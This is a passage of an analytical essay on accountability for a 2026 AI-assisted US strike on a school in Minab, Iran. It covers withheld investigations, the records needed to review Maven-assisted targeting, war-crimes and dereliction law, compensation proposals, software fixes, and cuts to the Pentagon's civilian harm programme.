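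The US Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (DTM-26-001, June 9, 2026) does little to change this. The memorandum regulates what officials say in public. They may not cite as authoritative any casualty figures from organisations that the United States lists as terrorist, from government bodies those organisations control, or from anyone who relies on their figures. If officials have no credible figure from an appropriate source, they must say that the department cannot provide an assessment at this time.

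The memorandum does not require anyone to report a strike or to record how AI contributed to it. Its only record-keeping rule covers records that staff create under the memorandum itself. It leaves investigators free to follow up a death that a listed organisation reported. It is likely to affect outsiders, who may get fewer official figures from places where an armed group runs the hospitals.

### What is unknown about Minab and what is withheld

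The accounts that officials have given reporters suggest that it is possible to determine what happened at Minab. President Trump said in July 2026 that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened there, or that there could be "a conclusive report".

Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard check on what a weapon hit and what it did. These indicated that the United States was responsible. The outside general's findings followed in April. On October 15, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that it named much the same causes as officials had described in September. Advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until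 After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report. The Pentagon still had not released it in late November, though if these accounts are right, investigators had already reconstructed the main causes.

Other answers may be missing because nobody looked for them. In the third stage of a battle damage assessment, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab, although Cohen's sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said the outside inquiry was meant to replace it, because the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved. That concern is fair, since the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database that contained the wrong entry. But one source said the agency's analysis could have served as evidence without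 the agency deciding who was at fault.

The sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, the same kind of analysis had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

An inquiry into the Minab strike probably can't establish whether a reviewer with another hour would have noticed the playground. What Maven displayed about the school can be recovered only if someone saved it, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone did. The Pentagon could settle that question without revealing secrets by publishing a list of the records its investigators had, without their contents.

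Congress has tried to get the findings. In June, senators proposed withholding much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he submits "unredacted civilian harm investigations", including the one on Minab, according to WOKV, a Florida broadcaster. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators also asked for an unclassified account. The military can admit serious harm when the law requires a report. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the military accepted that death toll, from two strikes in Yemen in 2025, in a review Congress required. But admitting the deaths is a smaller step than explaining the decisions that led to them.

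### A minimum record

A force would have to save at least the items below for an outsider with a security clearance to be able to review an AI-assisted strike. Most concern a single target and would take up little storage. The last column is based on what the US military and its officials have made public.

| Record | What it would settle | Does a force keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| A note that AI contributed, and at which step | Whether to examine software at all | Partly. One US agency labels its AI-generated products, but Central Command could not say whether AI assisted a 2024 strike |
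| Model version and settings | Whether anyone can repeat the result | Unclear |
| Input data as it stood, with dates and sources | Whether the error came from the data | Partly. US target folders hold intelligence on each site |
| The screen as the user saw it, including warnings | What the reviewer could have noticed | Unclear |
| Alternatives that the software did not display | Whether it had grounds for doubt | Unclear |
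| What each user opened, typed and clicked, with times | Who checked what | Unclear for Maven, though commercial data platforms commonly log this |
| Doubts that anyone raised, and who received them | Whether a warning reached the decision maker | Partly. The 2019 note on the Minab site survived, but in an unlinked tool |
| Legal advice, civilian harm estimate and approval | Who decided, and on what advice | Yes, for deliberate US targets that go through the full review |
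| Video, radio traffic and damage assessment | What the weapon hit | Yes, for many US strikes |

Most of the records that armed forces are known to keep are ones they kept before AI. It is unclear whether the records that matter most for explaining a recommendation exist.

The problem in the row on doubts may be the easiest to fix. In a July 2026 letter, U.S. senators asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target once they do. An answer would show whether the military now has a way to handle such warnings that doesn't depend on one analyst's persistence.

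If the only copy of the record is held by the command that carried out the strike, or by the company that made the software, someone with an interest in the outcome can lose or destroy it. A force could give a copy to an independent inspector. To keep the contents secret, it could give the inspector only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The force also has to keep the record for years. The military acknowledged al-Rawi's death in a review more than a year after the strike, and NPR was still challenging the official account of the Barisha raid in 2023, four years later.

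## Finding the person at fault

A complete record of a strike would show who did what. To punish someone, a court or commander also needs a rule that the person broke and, for most rules, proof of what the person knew or intended. The claim that existing accountability processes carry over therefore assumes that someone involved in a bad AI-assisted strike can be punished under an existing rule. That person could be guilty of a war crime, responsible for a subordinate's war crime, or guilty of an ordinary military offence. The state can be responsible even if no individual is.

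### War crimes and recklessness

Breaking the law of war is not always a crime. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to let prisoners of war have musical instruments, but Rona, in *The Iranian School Strike*, knows of no war crimes law that covers a refusal.

Whether a mistaken attack on civilians is a crime depends on the attacker's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. Its general rule requires both intent and knowledge, and knowledge includes being aware that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who attacks a clinic sincerely believing it is a missile store does not meet that standard, even if the belief was careless.

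Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is enough for a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, sets out the case that it is. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilful", and in the Galić case the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians, but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so.

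The US military generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately, and Just Security doubts that a charge based on what an attacker should have known would succeed under the Rome Statute. The dispute over what an attacker must have known or intended matters for AI-assisted strikes because the people involved rarely choose to hit a building they know is a clinic, and more often accept some risk that a building they know little about is one.

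### Responsibility for subordinates

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes by subordinates. The prosecution must prove that a subordinate committed a crime and that the superior had effective control over that person, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it.

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if, in the circumstances, they should have known about a crime, while a civilian superior is liable only if they knew about it or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Just Security's analysis of Minab applies the civilian test to commanders. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) relies on the military test, which it describes as a negligence standard.

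The looser test lowers what the prosecution must prove about the commander's knowledge, but it still requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, that requirement is not met.

### Military offences and state responsibility

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for US forces, does not list war crimes separately. Prosecutors use general offences such as murder, which suit the killing of a prisoner much better than a mistaken strike. Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the code, fits a mistaken strike more closely. According to Just Security, the prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It need not prove that the accused wished to harm civilians. But Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, and the duty has to be definite.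 If reviewers were not ordered to open a recent image, it is harder to show that one who didn't was derelict.

A state is responsible for its forces' violations even if no individual is proven to have had a guilty mind, and it owes full reparation for the harm. Rona lists bodies that could handle such a claim, including the International Court of Justice and the UN Security Council. The court can act only if it has jurisdiction, and the United States has a veto in the Council.

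### One strike and five people

Suppose software flags a clinic because an old database entry still lists the building as a missile store. A captain opens the target folder for less than a minute and approves the target. A general signs the list of 300 targets, and the strike on the clinic kills 12 patients. The clinic had scored 74 and was on the list only because a colonel had lowered the minimum score from 90 to 70 a week earlier, when the staff ran short of targets. The civilian who manages the database had left the entry unchecked for longer than agency rules allow. An engineer at the software company had written code that removed the date from each entry before displaying it.

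| Person | War crime | Command responsibility | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain who approved the target | Unlikely, because the captain believed it was a missile store | No, because the captain commanded nobody involved | Possible if orders required a closer look |
| General who signed the list | Unlikely, for the same reason | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Possible if the general knew that checks were not getting done |
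| Colonel who lowered the threshold | Only if recklessness is enough and the colonel knew the risk | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Likely if a rule required a new test |
| Database manager | No, because the manager knew nothing of the attack | No, because the manager had no control over the forces | No, because the manager is a civilian |
| Company engineer | No, because the engineer knew nothing of the attack | No, because the engineer had no control over the forces | No, because the engineer is a civilian |

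The captain's defence is ignorance. Scharf and Bazzy observe that an operator in this position did intend to strike the target on the screen, so the question is whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake. That test can reward people for not looking. A captain who opened the latest image, saw patients queuing and approved the target anyway would be far more likely to be prosecuted than one who never opened it. A dereliction charge corrects for this if opening the image was part of the job. But if the captain's orders were to trust the software and clear 300 folders in a shift, the captain did what the orders required.

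The colonel may be the most blameworthy of the five. Suppose the colonel had seen a test in which nearly half the buildings scoring 70 or more were civilian. The colonel would then know that some of hundreds of strikes would hit civilians, though not which ones. That looks like awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events.

But that kind of knowledge alone would incriminate almost everyone who runs a large campaign. If 1 percent of targets are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 1,000 contains no errors is about 1 in 23,000. The colonel differs from a careful commander in the size of the risk and the lack of a good reason for taking it. A court that accepts recklessness could consider both, while one that requires intent to attack a civilian object would probably acquit. The colonel could also argue that changing a setting is not an attack. In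 *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) treats it as unsettled who launches an attack when such systems are involved.

The database manager broke an agency rule and could be fired for it, as a CIA officer was after the Belgrade embassy bombing. The engineer may have broken no rule, because the contract did not require the screen to show dates. Victims have little chance of winning a suit against the company in the United States. After the Vincennes disaster, relatives of the dead sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because US law bars suits over combat activities in wartime.

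State responsibility is the only route that doesn't depend on how fault is divided among the five. The United States could argue that the captain's belief was reasonable and that the attack therefore did not violate the rule of distinction. But it would still have to explain, under the duty to take precautions, why nobody had checked the entry.

### Classifying the Minab strike

Most of the lawyers quoted here think the Minab strike broke the law of war, but they disagree about which rule it broke and whether anyone committed a crime. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after attacks that kill civilians.

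*AI, international law, and the Minab test* calls the direct targeting of the school a clear violation of the principle of distinction. Rona doubts this, assuming the attackers believed in good faith that the building was part of the base. Just Security takes a middle position. The target must actually be a military objective, but the United States accepts a reasonable belief that it is one, so the dispute becomes whether the attackers' belief was reasonable.

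Rona and Just Security agree more about the duty to take precautions. Rona thinks the strike almost certainly violated it, and Just Security reaches much the same conclusion. But this duty has the weakest criminal sanction. Rona, who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, writes that states deliberately left failures of precaution out of the Rome Statute because they considered the standards too vague. The court would have no jurisdiction over Minab anyway, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

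Rona instead finds a crime in American law. The US War Crimes Act incorporates parts of the 1907 Hague rules, one of which requires attackers to take all necessary steps, as far as possible, to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that a school fits this description, especially in an Islamic republic. That is plausible, but the argument is weakened because the list does not mention schools. Just Security describes other parts of the act, which punish murder and intentional injury but exclude collateral damage.

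In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that the staff could hardly deny at least having accepted the risk. The public evidence does not establish this. A careful reviewer would have known from the playground that a school was there, but a reviewer who never looked at an image may have had no idea.

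Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge, if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a particular person. It considers command responsibility unlikely unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification.

Bo and Just Security wrote in March, and Kumar in April, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Those warnings apparently did not mention the school, so Just Security's objection to command responsibility still holds. But bypassing them strengthens the case for dereliction and for recklessness, because a commander who bypasses a warning to save time has knowingly accepted some risk. The size of that risk depends on what share of the flagged entries were wrong and what the commander knew about that. The risk would be much greater if one entry in ten was wrong than if one in 1,000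 was.

The timing of the missiles could also matter. Just Security reports that there were three hits and that, after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and telephoned parents. If anyone in the chain of command learned that children were there and could still have stopped a later missile, that person could no longer plead a mistake about the target. No public evidence shows that anyone learned this in time.

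Rona expects the people who set policy to be at greater risk of prosecution than those who carried out the strike. Subordinates would be liable only if they followed an order that they knew was unlawful or that was manifestly unlawful. Senior officials could be liable if they knew or should have known that their policies would lead to fatal violations. Rona suggests that a prosecutor could use Defense Secretary Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" if those remarks led to changes that caused the strike. Hegseth could not be charged with dereliction, the easiest charge to prove, because he is a civilian. Rona sees no prospect of a war crimes prosecution under the present administration, but a later one could bring charges because the act sets no time limit for war crimes that cause death.

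In April, more than 100 US-based experts in international law concluded in a joint statement, quoted by Kumar, that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if the people responsible were reckless. This cautious view still seems right. The UN mission found in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, but a conviction requires much stronger proof. Legal scholars were still examining the case in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers whether the strike was a violation, and their *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* covers accountability. The best evidence about recklessness is probably in the inquiry that the Pentagon has not released.

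### The responsibility gap

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that AI leaves nobody to blame. He imagined a weapon that learns from experience and chooses its own targets. Its programmers could not predict those choices, the commander could not control them, and punishing a machine would be meaningless. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

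With a decision support system, a person still approves each target, so Sparrow's gap should not arise. The clinic example suggests that a similar gap can arise in another way. All five people controlled something, and several were careless, but nobody both controlled the strike and knew about the building. At Minab, the commanders controlled the strike, while the analyst who recorded the change in 2019 knew about the building.

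Kevin Jon Heller replies that mistakes by humans go unpunished too. A soldier who genuinely mistakes a bus for a tank and destroys it has not committed a war crime, and neither has a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap caused by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. The American record supports his claim that human mistakes go unpunished. Kumar describes a strike on a mosque in Syria that killed 38 people, five of them children. A UN commission found that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, but the United States found no one at fault.

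Bo replies to Heller that the existing gap is a poor standard because it is avoidable. It comes partly from laws that mainly punish intended harm and partly from a lack of political will. Calling a death a "mistake" can also hide a failure that the organisation could have foreseen. Bo draws on the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how the person estimating casualties can blame pressure from the commander, while the commander can blame the estimate. When software assists the decision, both can also blame the software.

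Bo also objects that human and machine errors can't be cleanly compared, because each causes the other and there are no good statistics on human mistakes in targeting. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promises that AI will reduce the number of unpunished mistakes, but it applies equally to critics who say that AI has already increased it. Heller's comparison is still the right way to find out whether AI makes accountability worse, though Bo is right that leaving as many mistakes unpunished as humans do now would be no achievement.

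Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, worries that the last human in the process will take the blame. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. Bo cites Elish's finding that investigators of some accidents kept blaming the pilots even as automated systems took over more control of the aircraft. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each target could likewise be blamed for an error that the rest of the system had made almost unavoidable.

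Military precedents do not fit this pattern well. After Kunduz and Belgrade, the penalties reached well beyond the aircrews. More often, responsibility spread across so many people that nobody received a severe penalty. Software could make Elish's pattern more likely, though. If a log records which officer clicked "approve" but not which one chose the threshold, investigators will find the first officer much more easily.

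### Whether AI changes the answer or only the proof

None of these offences has a special version for strikes that involve AI. Much of the difference AI makes is in how hard they are to prove. In the Asser Institute's analysis, Bo expects opaque software to make it harder to find out what went wrong, and missing records would make it harder still. But AI can also affect whether someone is guilty, because it changes what people know and believe.

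A reviewer who signs a folder knowing that nobody has checked it consciously takes a risk. A reviewer who trusts Maven to flag stale intelligence, as some staff reportedly did before Minab, may not be consciously taking a risk, even though the target is just as wrong. Misplaced trust in software can therefore turn a possible case of recklessness into one of negligence, which is not enough for a war crime. Such trust is also a reason to doubt the reported official view that Minab was a human error rather than a technological one. Völkerrechtsblog questions whether anyone can separate the two when software shapes how staff handle intelligence and make decisions.

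Software can also make fault easier to establish. A commander who has received a report on the system's error rate, or dismissed a warning on the screen, cannot easily claim to have been unaware of the risk. Bo also argues that setting up a system that doesn't show the age of its data would itself violate the duty to take precautions. The colonel who changed the threshold made a decision that an investigator could examine, whereas an analyst who gradually becomes less careful may leave no such evidence.

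Bo expects future cases to focus less on people who order unlawful attacks and more on people who fail to supervise a system. Those cases would depend on whether the accused could have foreseen the harm. When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so nobody knows which of these arguments judges will accept.

### Proposals to widen criminal liability

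Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders have a duty to train subordinates, to stop their violations and to discipline them afterwards. For software, training would mean designing and testing the system properly, and stopping violations would mean monitoring it and being able to halt it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, so the looser "should have known" test could apply to engineers as well as military officers.

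The proposal puts responsibility closer to the people who make the important choices. But command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one because, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, it has no intent. The engineer also had no power to stop the strike, so "commander" is a strange description. Scharf and Bazzy believe judges can adapt the existing doctrine without new rules. That seems optimistic, since the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and not to extend it by analogy.

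They also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga as an accessory for knowingly contributing to a group's crimes. But the killers in that case meant to commit those crimes, whereas in a mistaken strike there may be no criminal to assist.

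Other scholars favour strict liability, which would drop the need to prove a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy reject it because international criminal law reserves punishment for personally culpable people. They are right to, at least for prison sentences, because a captain who did everything the rules required should not go to prison for an error in a database.

*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption of recklessness against commanders who authorise high-risk decision support systems or fail to prevent their use. Commanders could rebut it by showing due diligence. This would shift the burden of proof to the people most likely to have the evidence, and would give them a reason to keep it. In the clinic case, the colonel would have to produce evidence that the lower threshold had been tested. But the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden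 of proof, so the International Criminal Court probably could not apply the presumption unless states amended the treaty. The presumption would work better in administrative discipline, where a command could remove a colonel who had no evidence of a test.

### Compensating victims without finding fault

In her 2022 article *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof argues that the law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap, because victims have no claim of their own when a lawful attack goes wrong. She proposes an international system in which states would pay for the harm they cause to civilians, whether or not they broke the law. Criminal trials would continue for people who deserve punishment.

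Under such a system, the families in Minab would need to show only that an American missile hit the school and that they lost someone. They would not need Maven's logs, the reviewer's name or proof of what anyone was thinking. They would receive the same payment whether the mistake came from an analyst, a threshold or a line of code.

The United States already pays for some accidents, but usually as a voluntary gesture without admitting fault. Kumar points out that these payments are not meant to meet the international standard of full reparation, which also includes rehabilitation and other redress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down their airliner, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, without adjusting for inflation, compensation for the 157 deaths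 that the UN mission counted at Minab would be about $24 million to $47 million. Amnesty International asked the US authorities in March for reparations as well as prosecutions, according to JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school* (2026).

States that often go to war have an obvious reason to refuse a duty to pay for every accident. Claims from enemy territory would also be hard to check, and a government might pressure families to inflate their claims or take the money from them. A rich state might even come to accept civilian deaths as an expense, but without the duty it can already accept them and pay nothing. Rona notes that companies face regulators, courts and customers when their products injure people, while armed forces face few such pressures. Having to pay for each mistaken strike would add one, and the defence ministry could compare the payments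 with the cost of checking the database.

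## Correcting the system as well as the people

An inquiry into a bad strike protects other people only if somebody acts on its findings. Armed forces usually act on them by retraining, reprimanding or removing whoever was at fault. Existing accountability processes carry over to AI-assisted decisions only if these remedies still change later conduct when part of the fault lies in software or data.

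The remedies had a mixed record even before AI. US officials promised better databases of protected sites after the Belgrade embassy bombing, but in 2026 a target database still listed the Minab school as part of a base. According to ProPublica, RAND researchers who studied the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa concluded that military leaders "too rarely learned any lessons from strikes gone wrong".

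### What retraining cannot fix

Suppose software flags a clinic as a missile store using old intelligence, and nobody can see its age because an engineer's code strips out the dates. After the strike, a commander sends the officer who approved it on a training course. The officer comes back determined to check dates, but the screen still doesn't show any. The screens in other headquarters don't show them either, and nobody there has heard of the case.

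Crootof cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where a confusing navigation interface led to an accident that killed 10 sailors in 2017. Punishing the crew would not have made the interface clearer for later crews.

To correct a faulty system, a force needs a named owner for the fault, with the authority and money to fix it. Engineers then have to change the software and test it on the case that went wrong and on others, because a repair can break something else. The force also has to tell every unit that uses the software what was wrong with it. Some units will have approved other targets without seeing the dates, and they can find and recheck those targets only if the force kept a record of what the software displayed.

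Naming an owner might have mattered a great deal at Minab. The Defense Intelligence Agency ran the database, Central Command approved the targets, a Pentagon office managed Maven, and Palantir built it. If the Pentagon had tried to write down which of them was responsible for flagging outdated intelligence, it would probably have discovered the misunderstanding between Palantir and the staff.

Discipline is still useful because updating the software does not make commanders less willing to bypass warnings, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

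### One flaw and 100,000 users

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

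In a hypothetical force, 200 units each assess 50 buildings a week with the same software, and a flaw hides the date on 1 percent of them. The force therefore assesses 100 buildings a week with the date missing. One analyst with the same blind spot, assessing 50 buildings a week, would miss a date about once every two weeks. A colleague with different blind spots might catch that mistake, but every copy of the software hides the same dates.

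A repair spreads as widely as the flaw. If all 200 units install it overnight, the flaw is gone by morning, whereas no army could retrain 200 staffs that quickly. But if ten units on isolated networks keep the old version for four more weeks, they will assess 20 more buildings with missing dates. If nobody noticed the flaw for its first ten weeks, about 1,000 earlier assessments also need rechecking.

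Updating the software does not immediately change users' habits. Roughly half of Maven's users must have joined since January, which means that many of them never used the version that was running before Minab. They need to know what the software does not check, and a repair notice written for engineers may not cover that. Units also adapt the software to their own work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said approvingly that operational staff take the process and "reconstruct it". A unit that has built its own procedures around Maven may not use a new warning as its designers intended.

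### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information to show civilian activity near a target. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

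These changes address much of what reportedly went wrong. A search of public sources could have found the Minab school's website, and software that looks for oddities on its own doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing them first. But the software helps only if it runs on every target, not just when an analyst asks, and it is unclear whether Maven's does.

The new warnings may also be harder to dismiss than the general ones that commanders bypassed in February, because a warning that a school's website lists this address is much more specific. But if the software raises hundreds of weak warnings, commanders in a hurry will probably bypass those too.

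Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an entry can stay wrong after an analyst drops the target. Anyone who reads the database through another program then sees the old description. Maven also cannot remove a target from a list on its own, so each warning needs a person with the time and authority to act on it. It will not find a clinic that has no website, roof sign or entry on a public map.

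Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. The changes after Minab support him, since engineers apparently added the checks within months and without a scientific breakthrough. But nobody has published a test of how well the checks work. An obvious test would be to run the new version on the old Minab entry. Engineers would also have to try it on mistakes they had not seen while building it, because software designed with Minab in mind might catch that error and few others.

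### Whether new checks repair human review or replace it

An automatic check adds protection if people keep looking as carefully as before, but some of the benefit is lost if they start to rely on it. The figures below are invented. They assume that 2 percent of targets are wrong and that the software and the reviewers make mistakes independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Targets | Errors the software catches | Remaining errors reviewers catch | Errors missed |
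|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 1,000 | None | 50% | 10 |
| Good check, same care | 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 4 |
| Good check, less care | 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 6.4 |
| Weak check, less care | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 11.2 |
| Good check, less care, more targets | 2,000 | 60% | 20% | 12.8 |

A good software check helps even if reviewers become much less vigilant. A weak one can leave the force worse off, because it doesn't make up for the vigilance the reviewers lose. The danger in the last row may be the most realistic. A command that trusts its new check could approve twice as many targets, and then miss more errors than it did without the check. A command can find out which row it is in by slipping known errors into the list and counting how many the reviewers catch with the check switched on.

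The Pentagon has been adding AI to civilian protection while cutting the people who do it. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant developed by the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence cut the time for an assessment of the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That figure measures speed, not accuracy. The centre also used Maven to develop a tool that gives field commands a fuller picture of civilians nearby, which a defence official called a "better layer of protection". The official may well be right, but the tool is much less useful if a command has only one specialist to interpret the results.

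### The civilian harm programme

For a few years the US military had a programme for learning from such mistakes. It grew out of a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during President Trump's first term. After the Kabul drone strike in August 2021, President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, pressed for faster action. The Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022 and set up the Civilian Protection Center in 2023.

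Specialists would map where civilians were before an operation, and would check and update the no-strike list. Reports of harm afterwards would lead to an assessment or investigation, and the lessons would go into training. At Joint Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered reviews of errant strikes and used the findings to require changes. This account comes from the notes of Wes Bryant, who advised the programme and became a vocal critic of the Pentagon after losing his post. If it is accurate, the findings changed conduct there because a commander wanted them to.

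The programme had weaknesses even then. The Stimson Center, a think tank, found that the military remained slow to compensate victims and that outsiders had trouble monitoring some of the new policies. Bryant said that every command's first reaction to an allegation was to deny killing civilians.

The cuts began in early 2025.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | About 200 people | About 90 percent gone, according to former staff |
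| Civilian Protection Center | 40 people in January 2025 | Nine by the end of 2025 |
| Central Command's team | Ten people | One, with "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran war |
| Shared database of civilian harm | In development | Abandoned |

The lost database matters at least as much as the lost staff for learning from mistakes, though it gets less attention. Without one, each command may treat its errors as isolated accidents, and nobody can easily see that several came from the same kind of outdated entry. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in the war, some of which may have been Israeli strikes.

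Lewis argues that checking the result of a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. A force that doesn't check cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon is in roughly that position with Maven, because it can count the targets the software helped to strike but not the civilians who died in those strikes.

### Crootof's institutional argument

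Crootof argues that the Pentagon deserves the blame for Minab because of these cuts, even if AI turns out to have played a part. The 2022 plan had told staff to use AI to reduce the risk to civilians. The department followed it with a formal policy, about 166 new hires and institutions to carry it out, then abandoned most of this under Hegseth. In her view, the Minab strike looks like just the kind of mistake the programme existed to prevent. She therefore wants the military to overhaul how it makes targeting decisions, and warns against relying on suppliers to fix the problem. Suppliers have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, while taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians suffer the consequences of defects.

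She is more convincing about who is responsible than about what would have saved the school. The Minab entry was wrong before the programme began and stayed wrong while the programme had its full staff. The centre did not expect to reach full capability until late 2025, and one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined it even if it had been fully staffed. But former staff told ProPublica that they would have started checking the no-strike list as soon as the order came to plan for war with Iran, months before the attack. A building beside a naval base on the target list would have been an obvious place to check.

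Blaming an institution does not require excusing the individuals within it. Officials decided to abandon the harm database and approved a one-person team for a command preparing for war. Congress can question those officials even though no court is likely to convict them.

Opponents of the programme argue that the law of war and the normal targeting process already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Crootof cites contrary evidence from Afghanistan, where special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians makes a force less effective, though it does not prove that care improved results, since better intelligence could explain both trends.

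Cost is a weak reason for the cuts. A former adviser put the programme's budget at $7 million, less than 1 percent of the ceiling on the Maven contract, though the two figures may cover different periods.

### Reforms and what they would cost

Most of the reforms that lawyers, campaigners and former officials have proposed would support one or two of the premises behind the transfer claim.

| Reform | Premise it would support | Main cost or objection |
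|---|---|---|
| A cap on targets per reviewer | Reviewers have time to check | Fewer strikes early on, while the enemy can still move or fire |
| Required vetting | Reviewers have time to check | Could swamp the intelligence agencies |
| Date and source on the screen | Approvers can judge a recommendation | Some old records have no date, and users may ignore it |
| Tests before use and after each update | Approvers can judge a recommendation | Delays repairs as well as new features |
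| Retained logs | Investigators can reconstruct the decision | Creates secrets to guard, and staff may stop writing down doubts |
| Independent investigators | Investigators can trace fault | They need access to secrets, and the command may withhold their report |
| Suspension after grave harm | Findings change later conduct | May remove a useful tool when the fault lies elsewhere |
| Human Rights Watch's moratorium | Several, by waiting until they hold | Gives up AI's benefits, and enemies may not join |

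None of these does much to address the assumption that whoever applies an order can interpret it. To address that, a command would have to approve a system's settings along with the written rules of engagement.

Showing dates and keeping logs are the easiest reforms, and they barely slow anyone down. Required vetting would be practical if it covered only the riskiest cases. A command could require it for every fixed target that a public map shows near a school, clinic or place of worship. The Decoder mentions automated comparison with services such as Google Maps as one way to find anomalies for people to review.

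Testing is harder to get right. Crootof retells a trial in which eight Marines fooled a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The developers had evidently not tested it on people who behaved like that, and an enemy has good reason to behave unexpectedly. Thorough tests also take time. Testing two dozen changes to Maven one at a time, for two weeks each, would have taken 48 weeks, and staff would have kept using the flawed version in the meantime. Engineers could test several changes together, and could release urgent safety repairs early and test them more fully afterwards.

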